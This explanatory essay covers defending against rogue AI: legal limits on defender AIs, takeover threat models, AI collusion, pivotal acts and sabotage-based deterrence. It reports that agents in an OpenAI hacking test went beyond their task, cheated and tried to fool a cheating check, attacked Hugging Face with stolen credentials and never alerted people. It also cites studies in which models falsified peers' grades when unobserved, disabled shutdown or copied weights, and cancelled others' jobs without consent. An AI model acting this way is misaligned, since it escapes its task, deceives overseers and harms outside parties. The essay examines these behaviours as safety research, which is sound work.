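In most countries it is a crime to break into someone else's computer, even to remove a dangerous program. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, argue that a defending AI would have to stay within the law because it obeys people or organisations that are liable for what it does. They suggest that LeCun's good AI may not be allowed to stop the bad one. Its options would depend on which of five kinds of organisation it belonged to.

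| Legal form | What it may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' own systems | Few powers on anyone else's machines |
| Police | Use wider powers against lawbreakers | Only in its own country, and only once someone breaks a law |
| Army | Act against targets abroad | Must follow the law of war, usually can't act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad, perhaps outside local law | Other countries may retaliate if they discover it |
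| Sovereign, an AI that runs a state or closely advises its leader | Anything the constitution permits | May lack public acceptance, and would be extremely dangerous if misaligned |

Suppose a rogue AI has copies at a bank, at a university in the same country and in a data centre abroad. A security company working for the bank can delete the bank's copy, but it has to ask the university or the police to deal with the university's. The police can seize the university's server if they have legal grounds, but they need foreign help to reach the copy abroad. An army or security service might reach that copy without help, but it would risk a confrontation with the country hosting the data centre.

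An AI might also gain control without breaking any law, for instance by persuading people to hand over decisions and buying companies with money it had earned. The police would then have no grounds to stop it.

Laws could give defending AIs wider powers, but Otto and SammyDMartin warn that such laws could be hard to pass and dangerous in themselves. A defending AI that ignored the law could also provoke a public backlash, which would grow with the AI's power. They suggest that, in the extreme case, the AI might itself have to take over the world to keep acting even slightly outside the law.

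Developers' rules can also hinder defenders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with Claude models, but the provider's safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own hardware and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 events. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. Developers could solve part of this problem by approving known security teams before an emergency.

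### When the owner objects

If an AI has escaped, its owner and the people whose machines it has occupied will usually want defenders to stop it. Stopping an AI legally is much harder when it runs on its owner's hardware and the owner wants it left alone.

Otto and SammyDMartin describe two reasons an owner might refuse. The owner may not believe the AI is dangerous. A company whose income depends on a model has a motive to think the model is safe, although the company may be right. Or the owner may want the AI to take over, believing that it would govern better than people or that a rival's AI will otherwise take over first. In that case the AI might be doing what its owner intends.

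Without the owner's consent, perhaps only the police could stop such an AI, and only after it had broken a law. A court could act earlier if the law gave it that power, but it would need evidence, and the owner would hold most of it. Moving the AI to another country could put it outside the court's jurisdiction. If some countries made AIs legally responsible for their own actions, defenders might have to deal with the AI's rights as well as its owner's.

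### What lawful defenders have that a rogue does not

Obeying the law also brings advantages. A lawful defender has the help of banks and data centre owners, and it can raise money openly, hire staff, buy computing power and speak to the public under its own name. Each theft a rogue AI commits to get the same things may expose it.

Cooperation from machine owners matters most for removal. Suppose 10,000 copies of a rogue AI are running, 8,000 of them on machines owned by five cloud companies and the other 2,000 on machines with 2,000 different owners. The five companies can switch off 80 percent of the copies without anyone breaking into a machine. Removing the rest would still require contacting 2,000 owners separately, some of whom would never answer. A hunter-killer AI acting alone would have to get past the defences of all 10,000 machines.

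Without trusted communication systems, a defender could keep all its legal authority but be unable to prove who it was. In one of RAND's exercises, players pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A cloud company that received an urgent order to switch off 2,000 machines would then need to verify that the order was real. The players wanted trusted systems that would still work in such a crisis.

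### The cost of waiting for approval

A rogue AI can copy itself while people decide whether to approve action against it. If the number of copies doubles every d hours, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a decision that takes t hours. For example, if the number doubles every 6 hours, one copy becomes 256 during a 48-hour decision.

| Time to decide | Copies double every 6 hours | Every day | Every week |
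|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | ×2 | ×1.2 | ×1.03 |
| 1 day | ×16 | ×2 | ×1.1 |
| 2 days | ×256 | ×4 | ×1.2 |
| 1 week | ×268 million | ×128 | ×2 |

The six-hour doubling time is only an illustration. Air and colleagues' chain averaged 54 minutes per jump, but suitable targets were already in place. On the real internet, an AI would have to search for machines with the right chips, and growth would slow as those machines ran out. If it could reach only 10,000 of them, one copy doubling every six hours would fill them in a little over three days. After that, further delay wouldn't add any copies, but it would give the AI more time to use the ones it had.

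Delay can also decide whether repeated removals succeed. Suppose each search finds and removes 99 percent of the copies, and the survivors keep doubling every 6 hours. If defenders search once a day, the number of copies grows 16-fold between searches. Starting from 10,000 copies, there would be about 100 after the first search, 16 after the second and fewer than one, on average, after the fourth. If every search needs a new 48-hour approval, the number grows 256-fold between searches, so the total keeps rising even though each search removes 99 percent.

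This assumes that surviving copies are no better hidden than the ones already found. But the rogue AI could learn from each search which copies escaped and why, so later searches would probably find a smaller share of those that remain.

### Authorising a response in advance

People can avoid much of this delay by deciding before a crisis what a defending AI may do. Players in RAND's exercises wanted a detailed response plan, rules of engagement for rogue AI, and ways to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. Smith and colleagues also report that players in all four runs wanted international cooperation, including with China, and suggested setting up a private channel beforehand. Vermeer argues that planning would let many local and national authorities act quickly, which he prefers to one country taking a global measure.

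A useful authorisation would state what evidence the AI needs before it acts, which machines it may touch, what it may do to them and when its authority expires. For example, a cloud company's customers could agree in their contracts that a defending AI may disconnect a suspicious machine for two hours. The AI could then act within seconds and a person could review the decision afterwards, as the FBI recommends. If the number of rogue copies doubles every 6 hours, a copy that stays connected for those two hours would on average produce only about a quarter of another copy.

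False alarms limit how drastic the automatic action can be. If 1,000 data centres each have a system that wrongly shuts them down once in ten years, there will be about two wrongful shutdowns a week. A rogue AI might also plant fake signs of infection to get defenders to disconnect a power company or their own communications. If shutdown switches exist, an attacker who gains control of them could use them too. In two of the exercises, players raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed building such switches into many products.

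The people who write the rules also have to trust the AI that applies them. If a defending AI decides whether there is an emergency and gains extra powers during one, a misaligned defender could get those powers by reporting an attack that never happened. A separate group could confirm the evidence first, but it would need its own access to the affected machines, or it would see only what the defender chose to show it. This check takes time, so it makes most sense for actions that people can't easily reverse.

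## Whether AIs would act against other AIs

Legal authority and a quick decision don't help if the defending AI doesn't act. A misaligned defender might collude with a rogue AI against the people they work for. Even a defender with no such aim might protect another AI from shutdown, or notice an attack and carry on with its own work. Researchers have argued about collusion for years, mostly in theory, but the incidents and experiments of 2026 give at least as much reason to worry about AIs that notice a problem and do nothing.

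### Can people set AIs against one another?

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can use many superintelligent AIs without trusting any one of them. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he argues that AIs with different roles, training and information would find it hard to collude. Suppose one AI designs a vaccine, several others look for faults in it, and people decide what to do with the results. To get a harmful design through, the designer would need the help of every competent critic. It would have to identify the critics, contact them and make an offer that each believed, and any one of them could expose the plan. Drexler calls such a system an open agency, as opposed to a single AI whose workings nobody can see.

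One objection is that dividing up the work either produces AIs too weak to matter or leaves one of them capable enough to be dangerous alone. Drexler replies that his argument puts no limit on how intelligent the AIs can be. The argument depends on what the AIs know about one another and what they stand to gain, and people can arrange much of that.

Yudkowsky argues the opposite in points 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He thinks that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". People can't join such a deal because they can't examine a superintelligence's code and tell whether it will keep its word, but another superintelligence perhaps could. In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks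 its designs secretly wants paperclips. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to sharing the universe equally with any checker that approves a harmful design. If the checker can verify the commitment, both gain. Yudkowsky concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent AIs can probably behave like a single agent, even if people think they have set the AIs against each other.

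Drexler needs people to control what the AIs can tell one another, but Yudkowsky assumes the AIs hardly need to talk, because the design itself can carry the offer and a checker has to read the design to check it. People can't close that channel, though they can narrow it, for example by insisting on short designs in a standard format.

Drexler's argument also depends on the AIs being different. Copies of one model may not need to exchange messages to coordinate, since each can predict the others from what it would do in their place. But Yudkowsky's bargain is meant to work even between AIs with unrelated goals and origins.

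The hardest requirement in Yudkowsky's argument is that the checker must be sure the designer will keep its promise to share the universe once people can no longer interfere. He says that an AI of human-level intelligence couldn't verify this. Developers can't yet reliably read a model's aims from its weights, and a rival AI would have to do much better, perhaps without seeing the weights. His argument is therefore most worrying for AIs far beyond human ability. For the AIs of the next few years, Drexler's obstacles look real, provided the AIs don't cooperate out of habit.

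### When it pays to inform on the others

A plot among selfish AIs could be fragile. Suppose 20 equally powerful AIs plan to seize everything and split it equally, so each gets 5 percent if the plan works. It works only if none informs. People pay the first informer the equivalent of 1 percent, and an AI caught plotting gets nothing. An AI that cares only about its own share should join if it thinks the plan has more than a 20 percent chance of success.

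A slight loss of trust is enough to break up the plot. If an AI thinks each of the other 19 has an independent 5 percent chance of informing, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.95^19, or 38 percent, so it joins. If it thinks each has a 10 percent chance of informing, the chance that they all stay silent drops to 14 percent, so it informs.

People could reduce that trust by staging fake plots. If nine out of ten invitations to conspire are tests, an AI that thinks a real plot has a 38 percent chance of working should expect to benefit from less than 4 percent of the invitations it accepts. This works only if the AI can't tell the tests from real invitations, and current models are getting better at recognising tests.

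The example fails if the 20 AIs are copies. An AI that decides to join can then expect the others to decide the same, so it would see almost no risk of one defecting. The AIs also have to believe that they would be rewarded for informing. People would have good reason to retrain or delete an informer that had seriously considered joining, and an AI that foresees this may keep quiet.

### Would misaligned AIs keep one another in check?

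Some people hope that rivalry among AIs would protect humanity even if none of them were aligned. *Gaming the Future* (2022), a book by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark S. Miller, makes an optimistic case for a world with many powerful AIs. Human societies get good results from people who pursue their own aims, because institutions let them cooperate voluntarily and stop anyone from dominating. For example, the US Constitution gave the branches of government conflicting interests so that they would restrain one another. Duettmann and her co-authors want to extend such institutions to AIs, supported by much more secure computers, so that it is easier for AIs to trade for what they want than to take it.

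Others expect something more like peace between great powers. AIs might know one another's strength well enough to predict who would win a war, and the weaker side would give way without fighting. If no AI held more than about a fifth of the total power, one that tried to dominate would face a much stronger coalition.

Such a peace is hard to maintain when power shifts quickly. An AI that expects its rival to double its computing power next month may prefer to fight now, because the rival can't credibly promise not to use its advantage later. Rapid progress in AI would keep creating situations like this.

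Even a stable balance of power among AIs might not protect people. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland, a weaker neighbour, which no longer existed as a state by 1795. Each feared that the others would gain too much, so they agreed on the share each would take. People could end up in Poland's position, since they own the land, power stations and data centres that the AIs would want.

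For a while, people would have something to offer in return, because they run the mines, chip factories and power stations that every AI depends on. An AI with enemies would therefore want them as allies. But this bargaining power shrinks as robots take over the work.

AIs might also respect human property because they need secure property themselves. If the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weakest party, the weaker AIs might fear being robbed next and refuse to go along. This is the best reason to think a balance of power among AIs would protect people, but it fails if the AIs can agree to respect one another's property and not humans'. European states had a similar arrangement when they recognised one another's borders while seizing colonies elsewhere.

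Rivalry among misaligned AIs is most useful while people are still in charge. An AI that reports a competitor's escape helps people, whatever its motive. But once people can no longer reward or protect informers, the rivals have little reason to care what happens to people. Yudkowsky and Soares warn of this when they compare the situation to children governing a city of sociopaths.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

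The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved no balance of power and very little bargaining. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw, which was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for other agents.

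*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

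Most of the other 500 agents probably took no part because they had stopped running before the attack or arrived too late for it, not because they refused. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in, so at most about 50 stayed out.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused outright because it recognised the attack as malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and didn't look for one. A few took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

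If 700 agents each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the attack, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be less than one in a thousand. So either each agent's chance of reporting it was much lower than 1 percent, or the agents were not independent. They had a lot in common, since about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal OpenAI model and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI.

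The agents' motives were mostly practical. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 wanted to learn about or reach the program that scored the test, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. Many knew they were going beyond their instructions. One noted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents were trying to fool a cheating check that OpenAI was not running.

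Many agents also helped others at their own expense. Some with little time left deliberately risked failing their tasks to gather information for the group, sometimes after others pressured them. Explicit trades were rare. The agents didn't need the verified promises that Yudkowsky describes, because similar AIs with similar problems were already inclined to help one another. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may have contributed.

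The agents did sometimes restrain one another. One considered emailing a real researcher through a hacked account and asked the group for permission. Another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first dropped it. But the agent that objected had itself found the stolen credentials that others used against Hugging Face, so its objection to one kind of misconduct didn't show that it would behave well in general.

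None of these agents was assigned to guard anything. OpenAI had asked them to hack, given many of them impossible tasks and switched off the usual filters against cyberattacks. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would behave if people had told it to watch for rogue agents. It is much stronger evidence against the hope that ordinary AIs will raise the alarm unprompted, so Altman's "many, many AIs" may include few that would do so.

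### When nobody in the team takes responsibility

AIs can also fail to stop harm when they have nothing to hide. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model. In one task, the AIs had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445.

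The AIs had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams chose less safety than single agents did. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who worked on separate parts of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models.

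Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each expect someone else to help. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it if they did. Across all five models, single agents had an average advantage of 24 points over teams, which fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

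The pattern was less clear in a second task, where the AIs built a system to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference. A team that behaves well on one job may therefore behave badly on another.

Many obvious remedies didn't work reliably. Teams still fell short when agents reviewed one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't help. Naming one of them safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, worked much better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. In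 a separate test on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead made a team of Opus 4.1 agents behave better than a single agent.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found a similar reluctance to act when each agent worked for a different person. The study tested five models in 77 scenarios with shared resources, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. In the budget scenarios, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams had fewer active agents on average (1.6 compared with 2.6). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 percent. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop. Still, counting defenders isn't enough to show how many will act.

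At the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a day that was already full. In scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for one agent handling everybody. Lack of information was often not the problem, since in 80 percent of the cases where such a team missed a patient's deadline, some agent had every fact it needed by the end. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to put urgent patients off, to act on what they heard and to book before ending the call, the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The single agent, without those instructions, succeeded 84.3 percent of the time.

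These experiments involved no rogue AI. But defending AIs will probably work in teams too, with one reading logs, another patching software and a third watching accounts. Each might see a small part of an attack and assume that handling it is another agent's job.

### Protecting and shutting down other AIs

A defender also has to be willing to harm another AI's interests. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that all the models tested, which came from several American and Chinese developers, sometimes acted to protect another model. Some made deliberate mistakes in their work or disabled a shutdown process, and some copied the other model's weights elsewhere. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes critic models that pretended to grade other models accurately when they thought people were watching, then falsified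 the scores when they thought nobody was. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompts did not mention protecting anyone. The models learned about their relationship with the other AI from documents they found during the task.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, suggests that this behaviour may reflect a general tendency to protect others rather than solidarity among AIs. Five of the same models again protected other AIs, and did so more when they had worked well together in the past. But they protected a human employee who might be fired about as much as an AI that might be shut down. The replication also tested Qwen models of different sizes, and the larger ones tended to show less of this behaviour, though not consistently.

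If the cause is a general reluctance to see a colleague come to harm, clear evidence that the colleague is dangerous might overcome that reluctance. A model that inflates a colleague's grade might still stop one that was attacking a hospital. Either way, dishonesty towards overseers is a serious fault in a defender, because people would rely on its reports to decide whether to shut down another AI.

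Some models have the opposite fault and interfere with other AIs without permission. In the budget scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues tested, where agents could cancel one another's jobs, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back another agent's work without its consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced better results overall. At least some AIs, then, will act against others when it serves their goals. A defender needs to do this when people have authorised it, and otherwise leave other people's AIs alone.

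*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of Claude had contradictory tasks involving the same program. They agreed on a truce, which ended the conflict, but their users didn't get what they had asked for. A defender that made such a truce with a rogue AI might prevent some immediate damage but leave the rogue AI running. However, *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a summary of the same series of experiments, says that agents found it much harder to coordinate when they depended on one another's work.

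The investigation at OpenAI provided an unplanned test of whether an AI would report on others. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. It found much incriminating evidence, but it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first review didn't make clear that the change was malicious. A second reviewer suggested that the first review might have made the change sound too bad, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

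The investigators saw no outright lies in these reviews, but they weren't confident they would have noticed any. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader asked whether the investigators could have used Claude or an open model instead. Readers also objected that OpenAI had limited the questions and could remove material from the report. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

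### Designs that make opposition more likely

Using AIs from separate developers should help because they are less likely to share a hidden aim and because they differ in how they treat other AIs, as the cancelled jobs show. It doesn't guarantee independence, since developers use similar methods. But having one company's model review another's takes little extra work and avoids the weakness of asking a model to judge copies of itself. Developers could test how much this helps by planting known misconduct in transcripts and comparing how often each reviewer reports it.

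Drexler wants each AI to know and do only part of the work, because this makes a conspiracy harder to organise. But the programmers in the sepsis experiment also had narrow roles, and they neglected the safety of the whole system. People can limit most of the agents in this way if at least one can see the whole system and is clearly responsible for it.

Naming one agent as safety lead has the best experimental support of these measures. In the sepsis experiment, it required only one dedicated role, and it worked where reviews and general appeals to responsibility did not. But all the agents in that experiment were Claude models working towards a shared goal. If the safety lead is misaligned, the other agents may trust it and stop looking for problems, which would make a takeover easier. A second lead from another developer could check the first if each has to report to people separately.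 If the two leads only have to agree with each other, each may again leave the work to the other.

The case for rewarding AIs that report others is still mostly theoretical. A reward could break up a plot among selfish AIs, but it might also encourage them to invent plots or lure others into them, so people should reward only reports they can confirm. At Hugging Face, the obstacles were more basic, because some agents didn't think reporting was part of their job and others knew of no way to do it. Developers could give every agent a direct way to report to a person and an instruction to use it. An agent that wanted to cheat might ignore both, but only one of the 700 agents involved would have needed to report.

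## Acting before misaligned AIs are built

Safety leads and reporting channels help only once a misaligned AI is already operating. Aligned AIs might do more good by acting before one exists. If a careful developer reached each dangerous level of capability before anyone else, its AIs could strengthen the world's defences or stop others from building misaligned AIs. This would avoid many of the difficulties of tracking down a rogue AI, but the developer would have to get ahead and stay ahead long enough to use its lead.

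### How long a lead lasts

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why new abilities appear first at the leading companies and then spread. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the same money buys a better model every year. The access effect is that more people can afford any given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the biggest spenders also get more for their money, so they move on to new abilities while others catch up with the old ones.

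A dangerous ability, such as evading human control, will therefore probably appear first at one of the few companies that spend the most. Pilz and colleagues call the time before the ability reaches malicious or irresponsible people the critical period, and defences have to be in place before it ends. Suppose this period lasts six months. The leading company spends two months testing whether its new model is trustworthy, and the model then spends two months developing defences. If hospitals, banks and power companies need another four months to install them, the defences will be two months late even though nobody made a mistake.

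Six months is a realistic lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer can also lose its lead suddenly if it publishes its model's weights or someone steals them.

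After the critical period, the number of possible builders keeps growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, reaching a given capability costs 1/216 as much after three years (6^3 = 216). The table starts with a model that costs $1 billion to train and that five companies can afford. It assumes that the number of builders grows in inverse proportion to the cost, and that each builder has a 1 percent chance per year of producing a dangerous misaligned AI.

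| Years after the first model | Training cost | Builders | Chance that at least one produces a dangerous misaligned AI that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 5 | 5% |
| 1 | $167 million | 30 | 26% |
| 2 | $28 million | 180 | 84% |
| 3 | $4.6 million | 1,080 | over 99.9% |

The last rows are probably too pessimistic. Many people who could afford such a model wouldn't try to build one or would lack the skill, and leading companies keep their best methods secret. But even if only one in twenty possible builders tried in the third year, the chance would still be 42 percent. Aligned AIs that defeat one misaligned AI in the first year still have to deal with everyone who can build one later.

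The leader's defenders also improve. If it keeps spending $1 billion on each model, after three years it gets 216 times as much for that money as at the start, while newcomers spending $4.6 million only reach its original level. Pilz and colleagues suggest using this advantage for defence. Even if models stop improving, the leader can run many more copies than a newcomer. They warn that this may not be enough in biology, where a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one had designed.

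The advantage also shrinks if the leader stops to solve an alignment problem while everyone else's methods keep improving. A rival with a tenth of the leader's budget would then catch up in ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years, and one with a hundredth in about 2.6 years. If nobody can align models at that level, the leader can refuse to release its own, but others will still become able to build a similar one.

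### AI for AI safety

In his 2025 essay on "AI for AI safety", Carlsmith proposes using AI labour to make society better at dealing with misalignment, without waiting for human researchers to make a breakthrough. AIs could do alignment research, secure software, forecast risks and help governments negotiate and verify agreements.

He describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AIs help build even better AIs. In the safety loop, people safely use AIs to improve alignment and defences, which lets them safely use more capable AIs. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

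Suppose a developer's best AI is 12 steps below the most capable one it could handle safely. AI labour raises capabilities by three steps a month but raises the safe limit by only two, because people have to check the safety work. The 12-step margin disappears in a year. If the developer slows capabilities to two steps a month, the margin lasts as long as safety work continues at the same rate. Carlsmith points out that safety work may slow too, because holding back new models deprives safety researchers of better AI help.

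The best time for this work is the period Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, when AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but could not take over, given the precautions against them. If people can slow AI development for only a limited time, he thinks this may be the time to do it. Before then, AIs can't help as much, and afterwards people depend on the AIs choosing not to take over. Better defences would extend the sweet spot by raising how capable an AI must be to take over.

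Carlsmith admits that there may be no sweet spot, or that development may pass through it too quickly. Van Merwijk's symmetry thesis is a reason to expect this problem with hunting rogue AIs, but less of a reason to expect it with proving that software is secure.

Carlsmith considers three objections to using AIs for safety work fundamental. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, and so fail to get good work from AIs that could do it. Power-seeking AIs may do other work well but sabotage safety work. And any AI capable enough to help may already be capable enough to take over. His practical worries are that AIs may learn to do capabilities research long before safety research, that there may be too little time left, and that companies may not invest enough.

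Carlsmith's main reply is that refusing AI help would probably make things worse. AI labour will speed up capabilities research regardless, and safety research that relies on human labour alone will fall behind unless the world holds back AI for a long time. He thinks people should make an extremely serious attempt before concluding that the approach can't work. This is a good argument for trying, but it doesn't show that the attempt will succeed. He also concedes that a plan to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment deserves scepticism. Slowing down earlier might make it easier to slow down again later, because people would have practice.

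A commenter on the essay points out that developers differ in how capable they are and in what they can handle safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all the developers. One careful company could use the sweet spot while another rushed past it. The leader therefore has to share its safety research with the others, or someone has to stop them from building what they can't control.

### A pivotal act

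A pivotal act is a single large intervention that stops anyone from building a catastrophic AI. A common example is using an AI to design microscopic robots that destroy the world's specialised AI chips. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would accept an AI that could carry out such a task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Yudkowsky would accept those odds because he thinks extinction is nearly certain otherwise, but they look terrible to anyone who doesn't share that view.

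The AI would have to overcome every government and company that wanted to keep their chips. No existing law gives anyone the authority to do this, so the developer would have to act without permission or persuade a government to order what other countries would regard as an attack. A partial failure could start a war and lead whoever still had chips to hide them. Even after succeeding, the AI would have to keep watching people, because they could build new chips.

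Christiano argues that the risk can fall greatly without any particular act being pivotal, and Carlsmith agrees. Thousands of people and AIs could each secure some software, improve a test or help negotiate an agreement, using only the authority they already have. This is much safer than a pivotal act, but it may not stop a determined builder who ignores the agreements.

### If aligned AIs spread instead

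Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that successful alignment could still lead to disaster if nobody stops AIs from spreading. He expects the first very capable AIs to follow their owners' orders, partly because this is easier than giving them good values and partly because the owners like power. If AI improves fairly slowly, these AIs won't have microscopic robots to stop rival projects, so they would have to sabotage the projects by hacking and then monitor everyone. This might fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

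More and more people would then own AIs that can improve themselves. Any owner could order an AI to hide, build automated factories, develop new weapons and attack by surprise. Herd compares this to a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, in which everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but anyone who waits risks being attacked first. He thinks that the first attacker would probably win, and that ruthless owners would attack sooner than decent ones.

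A commenter objected that if the first attack wins, as Herd claims, a pivotal act can't be as difficult as he says, because a successful first attack is a pivotal act. Herd accepted that the same abilities would serve for both. But he worries that decent people will hesitate to use them when an attack could cause mass destruction, and will leave the first move to someone worse. That answers the commenter, but it makes Herd's argument depend on how people behave as well as on what the technology can do.

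It also depends on attack having a large advantage over defense. If the leader's defenders improve as fast as Pilz and colleagues' model suggests, an owner who starts late may never catch up in secret. But Herd's argument requires only one hidden project to succeed. He notes that the world has survived with nuclear weapons so far, but only nine countries have them. He thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AIs could coexist for a while, though not indefinitely.

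He hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI will understand the danger and declare a worldwide moratorium. They would have their AIs enforce it with as little force as possible, and would share the benefits widely to give other governments a reason to accept it. But after discussing the post, he came to think that the first groups with such AIs would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one.

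### Enforcement by a coalition

States could agree on limits before anyone has a dominant AI. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two countries make a deal in 2029. All AI research becomes public, so each side can see what the other is doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately put themselves in a position to destroy each other's computing power.

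Aligned AIs would help mainly with inspection under such an agreement. An AI could examine the code and commands at a data centre and report only whether the operator is following the rules, without revealing commercial or military secrets. A treaty and national laws would give it access, and people could decide what to do about violations. The AI would therefore need far less power than one that carries out a pivotal act. Both sides would still have to trust it, since a misaligned inspector could approve a forbidden project.

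Limits on AI training become harder to enforce each year as algorithms become more efficient. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^27 operations. If algorithms become six times as efficient every year, the limit has to fall to about 5 × 10^24 after three years to keep capabilities where they were. That is less than half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Inspectors would have to watch many ordinary data centres instead of a few enormous ones. Publishing all research would make cheating easier to notice, but it would also spread efficient methods faster.

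*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail for a different reason. Supporters of a moratorium want countries to stop when an AI shows dangerous abilities such as hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too.

### Deterrence by sabotage

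Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on threats instead. If one country's AI project looked likely to give it dominance, or to escape its control, rival countries would sabotage the project. Knowing this, no country would attempt one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after Cold War mutual assured destruction, and believe the great powers are already more or less in this position.

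A government would start by spying on the project. It could then tamper with the training to make the model turn out badly, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a project can't easily protect itself. Building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as building normal ones, and rivals could sabotage them before they were finished. To prevent a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues want each country to make clear in advance what it would do at each stage, put its data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They also want strict controls on chips, because deterrence works poorly against terrorists and reckless regimes.

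Defensive AIs could help governments spy on, sabotage and inspect AI projects. Sabotage would not require a treaty, although it would usually break the laws of the country attacked. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which uses the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, can also work without any aligned AI, since people can damage a data centre with ordinary weapons. It is therefore one of the few options left if no developer can align a superintelligence.

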